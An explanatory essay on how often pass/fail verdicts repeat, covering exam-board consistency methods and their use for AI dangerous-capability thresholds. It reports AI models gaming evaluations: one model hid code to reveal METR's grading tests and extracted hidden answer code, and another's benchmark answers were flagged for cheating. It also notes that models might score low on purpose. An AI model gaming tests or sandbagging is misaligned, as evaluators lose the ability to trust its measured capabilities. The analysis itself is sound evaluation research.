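Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, 92% pass the first form and 93% pass the second. If the two verdicts were unrelated, a test taker would pass both forms 0.92 × 0.93 = 85.6% of the time and fail both 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.6% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, *C*, is about 0.861. The observed agreement is 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or 0.64.

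Kappa makes the test look mediocre, even though 95 of 100 examinees get the same verdict twice, because the pass rate is far from 50%. This is called the kappa paradox. If 48 examinees had passed twice and 47 had failed twice, with the same five people changing verdict, *C* would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.90.

Wolkowitz and Smith consider the paradox one reason licensing boards rarely, if ever, use kappa. This criticism of kappa seems a little harsh. Eight people failed the first form, and three of them passed the second, so a fail verdict was much less repeatable than the 95% agreement suggests. Passing people at random, 92% the first time and 93% the second, would have produced the same verdict 86% of the time. Kappa reflects this weakness, but as a single number that is hard to interpret without the table. When one verdict is rare, as "above the threshold" may be for AI models, it is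 better to publish all four cells of the table.

### One examinee at a time

Boards almost never have data from two sittings, because examinees remember questions and study between attempts, and a second form costs money to write and run. Wan, Brennan and Lee (2007) note in *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* that data from properly parallel forms are rarely available. Psychometricians therefore use data from one sitting to estimate how often a second would give the same verdict.

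Most methods for measuring whether two educational or licensing tests give the same verdict use the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between examinees. Reliability is also the expected correlation between scores on two parallel forms of the test. A reliability of 1 means that everyone would get the same score again, and a reliability of 0 means that differences in scores are all luck.

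Wolkowitz and Smith work through an invented exam with 10 questions, 100 examinees, a reliability of 0.60 and a cut score of 5. The scores are:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinees | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 22 | 12 | 13 | 5 | 4 |

The mean is 5.59, the standard deviation is about 2.31, and 71 people pass.

Subkoviak's 1976 method estimates each examinee's chance of getting the same verdict on two new forms of a test, then averages those chances. It treats someone who got 6 questions right out of 10 as having a 60% chance on every question. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries, that person has an 83% chance of reaching the passing score of 5 on a new form. The chance of the same verdict on two new forms is therefore 0.83²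 + 0.17², or about 0.72. It is 0.53 for an examinee who got exactly 5 and almost 1 for one who got 9. Wolkowitz and Smith leave this method out of their comparison, but applying it to their scores gives an average of 0.78 over all 100 examinees.

That figure is probably too high, because the method treats observed scores as true scores. Luck pushes some people's scores up and others' down, so observed scores are more spread out than true ones. When the cut score is near the middle, the extra spread puts too many people far from it and makes the verdicts look more stable than they are.

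Brennan and Lee proposed a correction in 2006. It pulls each examinee's proportion of right answers towards the group's mean until the proportions vary as much as true scores should:

corrected proportion = mean + √reliability × (observed proportion − mean)

In the 10-question exam the square root is 0.77, so the correction gives the examinee with 9 right answers an 82% chance of answering each question correctly instead of 90%, and the examinee with 2 right answers a 28% chance instead of 20%. Repeating the calculation with the corrected proportions lowers the estimate from 0.78 to 0.75.

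The binomial distribution only works for questions marked right or wrong. Lee's version replaces it with the multinomial distribution, which allows part marks. For a question worth 0 to 3 marks, it estimates each examinee's chance of getting 0, 1, 2 and 3, and uses these to calculate the probability of every total. If a test mixes question types, the method does this separately for each type and combines the results (the "compound" multinomial model), assuming that luck on one type is independent of luck on another. As before, it then squares each examinee's probability of landing in each category, adds up the squares, and averages the sums over examinees.

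Lee tried this on a state science test taken by 4,178 tenth-graders, with 40 right-or-wrong questions and 7 questions marked from 0 to 3. Three made-up cut scores divided the students into four categories. The estimates were 0.727 for consistency, 0.564 for kappa and 0.805 for accuracy, and the correction lowered them slightly, to 0.721, 0.536 and 0.800. The estimates for a pass-or-fail exam would normally be higher, because students can change category at only one cut score instead of three. The method also has to estimate four proportions for each student from only seven part-mark questions.

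Brennan and Wan's bootstrap method gives almost the same numbers through simulation. It builds new test forms for each examinee by drawing at random, with replacement, from that examinee's answers, and counts how often the verdicts match. It requires every examinee's answer to every question, and doesn't work if a section of the test has only one question.

### Modelling the whole group

Other methods model how true scores are distributed across the group instead of treating each examinee separately. Huynh, also in 1976, assumed that true scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and that observed scores vary binomially around them. This beta-binomial model can be used to estimate the share of examinees who would get the same verdict twice.

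The computation was laborious by the standards of the time, so Huynh also offered an approximation using the normal distribution, which Peng and Subkoviak simplified in 1980. Their method assumes that scores on two forms follow a two-dimensional bell curve whose correlation is the reliability. It takes two steps on the 10-question exam:

1. Lower the cut score from 5 to 4.5, since scores are whole numbers. This is 0.47 standard deviations below the mean, and 68.1% of a normal curve lies above that point, so this is the expected pass rate.
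2. Find the share of pairs of scores, correlated at 0.60, in which both are above that point. This is 55.0%.

So 13.1% of examinees pass the first form and fail the second, and by symmetry another 13.1% do the opposite. Consistency is 1 − 2 × 0.131, or 0.738. (Wolkowitz and Smith print 0.73, although the two percentages are theirs.)

Livingston and Lewis (1995), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*, published what is now one of the most widely used methods. It extends the beta-binomial model to tests with essays, part marks or weighted sections by working out the test's effective length. This is the number of separate, equally difficult right-or-wrong questions that would measure people as precisely as the real test does. The formula is:

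effective length = [(mean − lowest score) × (highest score − mean) − reliability × variance] / [variance × (1 − reliability)]

For the 10-question exam, this length is (5.59 × 4.41 − 0.60 × 5.36) / (5.36 × 0.40) = 10.0, as expected when every question is scored right or wrong. The method then rescales the scores to this length and fits a four-parameter beta curve to the true scores, with two of the parameters setting the lowest and highest possible true scores. At each true score, it uses the binomial distribution to find the chance of passing, and from that the chance of getting the same verdict twice. It adds these up over the curve and can adjust the result so that the predicted pass rate matches the real one. Because the method estimates the distribution of true scores, it gives accuracy as well as consistency. Its consistency estimate for the example is 0.75.

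The effective length means less than it appears to, because it depends heavily on the score range used to calculate it. Wan and colleagues applied the method to a bar examination with 200 multiple-choice questions and 10 essays. Their published figures imply an effective length of 54, calculated from the lowest and highest scores that candidates actually got, 113 and 264. With the full range of possible scores, from 10 to 320, the same formula gives about 242. In an earlier report, *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, Livingston and Lewis (1993) found that the range affected the effective length but had little effect on the estimates of consistency and accuracy. Most of those estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values.

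Wolkowitz proposed a simpler method in 2021 that assumes no particular curve. The typical gap between an observed and a true score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), which is 1.46 marks for the 10-question exam. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends 3 marks either side of the score, after rounding up. For an examinee who scored 4 and failed, the interval runs from 1 to 7. Of the 76 examinees who scored in that range, 27 failed, so the method estimates a 36% chance that this examinee would fail again. Doing the same for every score gives a consistency of 0.77.

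Wolkowitz and Smith admit there is no theoretical reason for choosing a 95% interval. The 36% chance of failing again also looks low, since the corrected version of Subkoviak's method gives 54% for the same person. The overall estimate is close to the others partly because such differences average out.

The five estimates for the same 100 examinees are:

| Method | Estimated consistency |
|---|---|
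| Subkoviak, uncorrected | 0.78 |
| Subkoviak, with Brennan and Lee's correction | 0.75 |
| Peng and Subkoviak | 0.73 as printed, 0.74 from the percentages |
| Livingston and Lewis | 0.75 |
| Wolkowitz | 0.77 |

Whichever is right, around a quarter of these examinees would get a different verdict on a second form. That is a high rate, but the exam is weak, with 10 questions and a reliability of 0.60.

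### Item response theory

All the methods above work from total scores or from the marks a person collected. Item response theory instead models each answer as the result of the person's ability and the properties of the question. In one common version, the chance that a person with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger people, and *c* is the chance that a very weak person gets it right by guessing. If *c* is 0.2, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly.

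Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, uses such models to estimate consistency. Lee estimates the properties of every question from the answers, calculates the probability of each total score at each level of ability, and sums the score probabilities within each category to get the probability of that category. Squaring the category probabilities and adding them gives the consistency at that level of ability, and averaging over the distribution of abilities gives the consistency for the group.

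Lee tested six combinations of models on a maths exam and on the science test described above. The maths exam had 35 multiple-choice and 18 written questions and was taken by 500 students. All six combinations gave estimates of about 0.88 for it, compared with 0.862 from the compound multinomial method and 0.855 from the Livingston-Lewis method. For the science test, the six combinations gave estimates between 0.733 and 0.753, compared with 0.721 from the compound multinomial method and 0.708 from the Livingston-Lewis method.

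The estimates differ mostly because the methods define a second test differently. The item response models assume that every question on the second form has exactly the same properties as its counterpart on the first, which makes the forms strictly parallel. The binomial and multinomial methods assume that both forms are random draws from the same pool of questions, so one form can be harder than the other and examinees get the same verdict less often. A consistency figure therefore means little without a statement of how alike the two tests are assumed to be. Two AI developers' test suites are less alike than the forms assumed by either group of methods.

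Item response theory also assumes that the model fits the answers and that one ability explains them. Neither assumption held very well for the science test. Between 13% and 85% of its questions fitted badly, depending on the combination of models, and one of two checks found that they measured more than one ability. The best-fitting and worst-fitting combinations still gave nearly the same consistency, 0.749 and 0.753. This is reassuring if only the consistency figure matters, but it also means that a plausible figure is no evidence that the model used to calculate it is good.

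### Checking the methods against known answers

Nobody knows the true consistency of a real exam, so comparing methods on real data shows only whether they agree with each other. Wan and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 examinees and a pool of 10,000 right-or-wrong questions and 1,000 written questions marked from 0 to 4, modelled on a real bar examination. They drew two random forms from the pool, calculated the share of examinees who got the same verdict on both, and repeated this 1,000 times. They took the average share as the true consistency and compared it with each method's estimate from a single form.

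The table gives some of the true values for a short exam (25 right-or-wrong questions and 2 written ones) and a long exam (200 right-or-wrong questions and 10 written ones). The average score was usually near 65% of the maximum.

| Exam | Cut score, as share of maximum | True agreement | True kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Short | 65% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Short | 80% | 0.87 | 0.33 |
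| Long | 50% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long | 65% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Long | 80% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Moving the cut score away from the average score raises agreement between verdicts but lowers kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement rises because fewer people score near the cut, where verdicts are most likely to change. Kappa falls because chance would produce more of that agreement. One test can therefore have higher agreement than another but lower kappa.

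Making a test longer raised kappa every time, but it did not always raise agreement. In one set of simulations, adding three written questions to the short exam lowered agreement at the 50% cut from 0.847 to 0.831. About 16% of examinees scored below 50% on the short exam and about 21% did on the longer one, so the same 50% cut was closer to most examinees' scores.

The normal approximation and the Livingston-Lewis method usually gave estimates within 0.02 of the true agreement. The uncorrected bootstrap and multinomial methods, which descend from Subkoviak's, did well when the cut score was far from the average score, but they overestimated agreement by up to 0.08 on the shortest exams when it was close. They also overestimated kappa on short exams by 0.10 to 0.18. With Brennan and Lee's correction, they became slightly more accurate than the first two methods. The Livingston-Lewis method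 estimated kappa at 0.23 for the short exam with the 80% cut score, where the true value was 0.33, and Wan and colleagues could not explain this error.

They also warn that their simulated scores were close to a normal distribution, which favours any method that assumes one. The results therefore don't show how accurate the normal approximation would be on a badly skewed exam.

### A real bar examination

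Wan and colleagues then took results from two American jurisdictions, which used the same 200 multiple-choice questions but different essays. They set an invented cut score at 65% of the maximum, which 36.5% of candidates passed in the first jurisdiction and 60.2% in the second. The estimates of agreement between two new forms were:

| Method | Jurisdiction 1 | Jurisdiction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.847 | 0.829 |
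| Livingston-Lewis | 0.846 | 0.836 |
| Breyer-Lewis | 0.866 | 0.853 |
| Compound multinomial | 0.867 | 0.854 |
| Compound multinomial, corrected | 0.857 | 0.842 |

The Breyer-Lewis method splits the test into two comparable halves and uses the agreement between them to estimate the reliability of the whole test. It suits this exam, which has parallel morning and afternoon sessions, but a different split can give a different estimate. It can't handle more than one cut score. Its estimates are close to the uncorrected multinomial ones, so Wan and colleagues suspect that it is also too optimistic.

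The methods' estimates differ by only about two percentage points, and all suggest that roughly one candidate in six or seven would get a different verdict on a second form. Other choices made more difference than the choice of method. When Wan and colleagues compared candidates' actual verdicts with one hypothetical form, instead of comparing two hypothetical forms, the corrected estimate for the first jurisdiction rose from 0.857 to 0.897 because, as they explain, luck then enters only once. But the uncorrected version of this calculation is essentially the one Lee uses for accuracy, with the actual verdict in place of the true one. A board wanting a higher figure could therefore report the result as consistency without making an arithmetic error.

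Changing the scale had a similar effect. For the second jurisdiction, they converted the scores to a combined scale and kept the cut at 65% of the new maximum. This moved the cut from a fifth of a standard deviation below the average to almost a full standard deviation below it. The normal approximation's estimate of agreement rose from 0.829 to 0.890, and kappa fell from 0.649 to 0.619.

A second conversion left the order of candidates almost unchanged and moved the cut score along with the scores, so consistency should have stayed the same. The multinomial and bootstrap estimates did stay the same. The normal approximation's estimate fell from 0.847 to 0.837 in the first jurisdiction, and the Livingston-Lewis estimate fell from 0.846 to 0.837. These two fell because both methods depend on the accuracy of a reliability estimate, which had dropped from 0.866 to 0.850.

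### Five more exams

Wolkowitz and Smith compared the Livingston-Lewis, Peng-Subkoviak and Wolkowitz methods on two simulated and three real sets of scores. They calculated consistency for every whole-number cut score on each exam.

| Exam | Examinees | Questions | Reliability | Lowest estimate at any cut | Largest gap between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, normal scores | 1,000 | 135 | 0.898 | 0.844 | 0.020 |
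| Simulated, skewed scores | 1,000 | 31 | 0.841 | 0.743 | 0.101 |
| Admissions | 6,785 | 50 | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.044 |
| Professional licence | 1,509 | 80 | 0.786 | 0.745 | 0.063 |
| Healthcare licence | 557 | 350 | 0.944 | 0.892 | 0.025 |

They give the overall range as 0.745 to 1.000, though one of their tables has the slightly lower 0.743. The top of the range isn't impressive, because it comes from cut scores that almost everyone passes or almost everyone fails. The bottom is more informative. At 0.745, about a quarter of examinees would get a different verdict on a second form, and this was on an 80-question licensing exam with a reliability that many people would consider acceptable. (The paper doesn't give the exam's actual cut score, so the real figure may be higher.)

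The methods disagreed most on the skewed simulation, where 307 of the 1,000 examinees scored 30 out of 31. With the cut at 30, the consistency estimates were 0.825 for Livingston-Lewis, 0.844 for Peng-Subkoviak and 0.743 for Wolkowitz. The Peng-Subkoviak method uses a normal curve, which can't reproduce so many examinees at one score, so it tends to overestimate consistency when scores are skewed and the cut is at a common score. Wolkowitz and Smith recommend the other two methods for skewed scores. The Wolkowitz method follows the observed scores so closely that it includes irregularities another group of examinees would not produce. The Livingston-Lewis software can fail to run if the cut is in a region where nobody scored.

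Unlike Wan and colleagues, they did not calculate the true consistency of their simulated exams. They found that the three methods mostly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three use the same reliability estimate and so could be wrong in the same way.

### How much consistency is enough

The only numerical guidance Wolkowitz and Smith offer comes from Subkoviak, who wrote in 1988 that tests used for serious decisions should be long enough to guarantee agreement above 0.85, and suggested at least 0.75 for a classroom test lasting a full period. On the corrected estimates, agreement for the bar examination would be slightly above 0.85 in one jurisdiction and slightly below it in the other.

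A fixed minimum for agreement doesn't work well when almost everyone gets the same verdict. In the example with 100 examinees, chance agreement was 0.861, so random verdicts with the same pass rates would, on average, meet the 0.85 standard. Subkoviak partly anticipated this by noting that agreement should be higher when passes and fails are very unequal, but he left readers to decide how much higher.

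Wolkowitz and Smith agree with 0.85 as a goal but think it is not always realistic for professional exams. Boards often write many questions at the level of a barely qualified candidate, which is also where the cut score is. They say this can put many scores near the cut and lower consistency, even if the exam is not a poor one. Reliability is also lower when examinees are similar, since there are fewer true differences to find. They suggest that each board decide what percentage of repeated verdicts it can accept and look for the reason when the estimate falls short.

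If 25% of verdicts would change on a second form of a test, candidates face the same inconsistency whether the cause is a weak test or many borderline candidates. But a weak test needs more or better questions, whereas a board with many borderline candidates may do better to retest them.

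## Do those methods work when the examinee is an AI model?

Candidates rarely take two tests, so exam boards estimate how often a second test would give the same verdict. An AI model can take the same test many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so a developer can observe part of its consistency directly. Most of the exam boards' other methods work less well for AI models, because they assume a large group of examinees and two tests written to the same plan.

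### A handful of examinees

The state science test that Lee analysed had 4,178 examinees. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a public table of results on METR's test of research engineering, covers 37 models and 7 tasks. A developer that runs a private suite only on its own models has far fewer models. The models also aren't independent of each other, since some are successive versions of one product, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, the top two in the Stanford table.

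A test's reliability depends on which models take it. Suppose chance variation in each model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points. In a group ranging from old, weak models to the newest ones, true scores might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a reliability of 400 / (400 + 25) = 0.94. If the group contains only this year's strongest models and their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, reliability is 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26. The test measures each model equally precisely in both cases. Several of the exam boards' methods take reliability as an input, so a developer could change its estimated consistency by adding old models to the group.

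This matters less for methods that treat one examinee at a time, such as Subkoviak's. They need only the examinee's chance of passing, which a developer can estimate by running the test repeatedly.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes suitable data. In one test, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. A trial succeeded if the program scored at least 80% on a measure that penalises both missed duplicates and wrong removals, and the cut score was success in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, so it fell below the cut score. If its true success rate is 4 in 30, the binomial distribution gives about a 20% chance that it would reach the cut score in 30 new trials, which takes at least 6 successes. Two new sets of 30 trials would then give the same verdict with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. That figure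 is uncertain because a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 4% to 31%.

Another test in the same card used 42 software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 9.65 of them on average over 20 attempts, far enough below the cut score of half the problems that luck could hardly have changed the verdict.

Unlike AI models, participants in uplift trials remember earlier attempts, so each repetition needs new people, and the choice of people becomes another reason for results to differ. In Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups' averages were well below the cut score of 80%, although one staff member reached 91%.

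Two developers' suites also aren't parallel forms, and using the same tasks doesn't necessarily make them so. Anthropic ran four of the RE-Bench tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the score of a solution given to the model and 1 is that of a human expert. Anthropic warned that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. A few months later, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave an average normalised score of 0.73 on RE-Bench. The two cards don't show how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the tasks and the set-up. (These scores are now history. In the Stanford table, which counts passes and failures instead, Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 0.97.)

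### What a rerun can reveal

Five things can change the verdict on a model, and running the same suite again reveals only one of them fully.

| Source of variation | What might differ | Does rerunning the suite reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run randomness | The model solves a task on one attempt and fails on the next | Yes |
| Tasks drawn | Other tasks could have tested the same capability | No, because the tasks stay the same |
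| Scorer | Another grader or another marking rule | Only a grader's random slips, not a constant bias or the effect of a different rule |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, fine-tuning, number of attempts | Only the effect of more attempts |
| Model version | The developer tests one version and releases another | No |

A rerun would not expose a model that scores low on purpose either.

### Which tasks were drawn

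One of the exam boards' methods deals with the choice of tasks, but it is easy to misread. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested it on an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of 10 statements, and the judge decided whether the answer contained each one. Zhu had built the answers from these statements, and so knew the correct marks.

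The judge produced usable marks for 180 answers and got 4.72% of its verdicts on individual elements wrong. Almost all its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those present.

Zhu then tried four pass marks. For each, the table gives the share of answers that the judge correctly passed or failed. It also gives the decision accuracy that the Livingston-Lewis method estimates, first from the judge's scores and then from the correct scores.

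| Pass mark out of 10 | Judge's actual accuracy | Livingston-Lewis, judge's scores | Livingston-Lewis, error-free scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

Error-free marking should have an accuracy of 1, but the method gives it 0.75 to 0.85 because it counts the sampling of checklist elements as error. It defines an answer's true score as the share of all possible checklist elements that it contains, and the 10 on the list are only a sample. If an answer contains 60% of all possible elements and the pass mark is 6, a perfect grader would find at least 6 of them on a random checklist of 10 only about 63% of the time. The method counts the other 37% as wrong verdicts.

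At three of the four pass marks, the judge's marking gives a higher estimate than perfect marking does, probably because the judge is lenient. Its leniency raised scores by 0.46 elements on average, which moved the typical score further above the lower pass marks and closer to 7.

The Livingston-Lewis method estimates whether a pass or fail would stay the same with another sample of checklist elements, and Zhu recommends it for that purpose. To learn how often the judge is right, a developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with marks known to be correct.

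For a dangerous capability test, the corresponding question is whether the model would get the same verdict on a different sample of tasks. Regulators should care about this because attackers won't be limited to the tasks in the suite. But the method assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, and test designers usually pick them deliberately. With a suite of seven tasks, it is hard to say what the larger pool would be.

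Zhu found similar problems with two other statistics. KR-20, which estimates reliability from how consistently the elements rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. The dependability index takes the pass mark into account and is easy to mistake for a probability of being right. It was 0.54 to 0.68 for error-free marking.

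The study used one judge, and the answers it marked repeated checklist elements word for word, so marking real answers is probably harder. The study also excluded thirty answers because the judge's output was unreadable, and counting all their marks as errors would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. These problems cast doubt on the 4.72% but not on the main finding, which comes from applying the method to error-free scores.

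### Who marks the answers

Running a grader twice shows whether it gives the same scores each time. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores both times, but a bad judge could have done the same. Zhu suggests keeping the answers and the checklist fixed and varying the wording of the marking instructions. In simulations with three wordings, estimates of the wording's effect were correct on average, but the estimate from a single study could be far off.

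Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 AI judges on about 541,000 judgments, mostly choices between two answers. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly consistent across reruns, with a reliability above 0.95. They also had the strongest bias towards an answer because of its position in the pair, which rerunning the test with the answers in the same order would not have revealed. Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's quality on one kind of material poorly predicts its quality on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on a benchmark of general conversation and 20th on one that includes mathematics and coding.

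One study set its judges' temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. It cites earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at that setting, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. A developer that reports a grader's consistency therefore needs to report the temperature too.

Human graders vary as well. Outside experts marked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to 33 questions on biological weapons, and Anthropic noticed that the manual grading introduced some variability. The model beat the expert baseline on 17 questions and needed 27 to reach the cut score, so the verdict would have changed only if the graders had marked at least ten more questions in the model's favor.

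### How the rules treat cheating

The choice of marking rule can change a score much more than inconsistent grading does. METR's June 2026 time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how the evaluators treat cheating. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

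METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

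METR did not use a numerical cut score. If a policy had set one at 50 hours, the model would have scored below it under the usual rule and above it under the other two, based on the same attempts. Neither extreme is obviously right, because counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

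METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A rerun with the same prompts and the same rule would therefore not fix most of the problem.

The suite can be imprecise even without this problem. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

Changes to marking usually have a much smaller effect. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its detection of cheating on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and marked nine more of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as wrong without running the test again. The score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. A change that small affects a verdict only if the cut score lies between the two figures.

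### How hard the testers try

Early cybersecurity tests give a stark published example of how much elicitation can change a model's results. In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which models look for flaws in small programs. The model saw the whole program and had to reply with only an input that would exploit it, without writing out any reasoning. Meta concluded that language models still had some way to go before they did well on such tests.

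Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same tests again. They let the model reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and they allowed it several separate attempts. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow tasks, where 1.00 means that it solved them all:

| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
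| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Meta had published a score of 0.05 for this model. Any cut score between 0.05 and 1.00 would have put the model below the threshold in Meta's test and above it in Project Zero's. Repeating the original set-up 20 times would have shown only a small part of this difference.

Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. The original prompt did not tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of a weaker model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with tools and 20 attempts.

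Some programs in a harder set of tasks turned out to have an unintended and much easier solution. After the repair, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.60 to 0.58, which put GPT-4 Turbo slightly behind. Only GPT-4 Turbo would have passed a threshold of 0.70, and only on the flawed tasks.

Glazunov and Brand did not conclude from a perfect score that the model was dangerous. They note that every task contained a flaw the model could reach through a single input, while much of real security research is finding where to look. Better elicitation corrects an underestimate of the score, but it doesn't show that the cut score is in the right place.

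### Which version was tested

Developers keep training a model while they test it, so the version they test may not be the one they release. Google's card covers two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March and May 2025. On the same 48 cybersecurity challenges, the results were:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 21 of 48 |
| May | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 22 of 48 |

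The difference between the totals is small enough to be due to chance, and Google would have to run both versions repeatedly to find out. Both versions received the same verdict. The March version had triggered an early warning for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the threshold, so Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version and concluded that the May version had not reached the threshold.

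The card gives no new results for the May version on biological weapons, automated AI research or deceptive behaviour, and Google relied on its tests of the March version. That is reasonable if the two versions are nearly the same, and they were on most general benchmarks. But the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, and tests of automated AI research depend more on coding than on any other skill. The March version was probably far enough from the automated AI research threshold for the change not to matter. With a model closer to the threshold, a developer could not safely assume that without testing the new version.

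## Why do wrong and inconsistent verdicts gather near the threshold?

Suppose a developer gives one model the same suite twice, with fresh tasks from the same pool each time, and keeps the model, the elicitation and the grading fixed. The two verdicts can then differ only by luck. (Other graders or better prompts can change a verdict too, as can a second developer's different suite, where more tasks may not help.)

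Let *p* be the chance that the model scores at or above the cut score. As with exam candidates, the two verdicts match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so the chance that they conflict is the remainder:

2*p*(1 − *p*)

This equals ½ − 2(*p* − ½)², which peaks at one half when *p* is one half and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A model whose true score is almost exactly at the cut score has about an even chance of reaching it, so its verdicts repeat least often.

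A test suite might have 50 tasks and a cut score of 30. If each run draws its tasks at random from a large pool and the model attempts each task once, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 30 or more | Chance that one verdict is wrong | Chance that two verdicts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.101 | 10% | 18% |
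| 0.60 | 0.561 | 44% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 0.952 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.9997 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Luck typically moves a score on 50 tasks by about 7 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50)). For a model with a true rate of 0.40 to reach the cut score, luck must raise its score by nearly three times that amount, while for a model at 0.50, less than one and a half times is enough. The suite is equally good in every row of the table, and only the model's distance from the cut score changes.

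### What more tasks can and cannot do

Two sittings conflict at least 18% of the time when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9. With 50 tasks, this uncertain zone covers true success rates from about 0.50 to 0.68. With 200 tasks and a cut score of 120, it covers about 0.55 to 0.64, which is half as wide. Halving the zone takes four times as many tasks because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

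For a model with a true success rate of 0.50, increasing each test from 50 tasks to 200 cuts the chance of conflicting verdicts from 18% to about 0.6%. For a model at the threshold of 0.60, the chance stays at about one half, even with 20,000 tasks.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved the same result for factories. Manufacturers often approve a process if an index of how comfortably its output stays within tolerance is at least 1.33, and they estimate the index from perhaps 20 to 50 measured parts. For a large sample of *n* parts, the chance of approval is approximately:

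Φ(√*n* × (true value − threshold) / *σ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *σ* measures how much the estimate varies. If the true value equals the threshold, the bracket is zero for any *n*, and Φ(0) is one half. The theorem excludes a process centred exactly between its two limits, where the index behaves less smoothly. For the 50-task suite, *σ* is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, and the formula gives roughly the same probabilities as the table.

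Jiang and Yang also analyzed real data on 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. They resampled each dimension's measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the approval decision changed. For the median dimension, it never or almost never did. But for about 8% of the dimensions, the less common decision appeared in more than a fifth of the resamples. An average over all 880 would have looked reassuring but given a buyer little information about the borderline parts.

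### Guard bands

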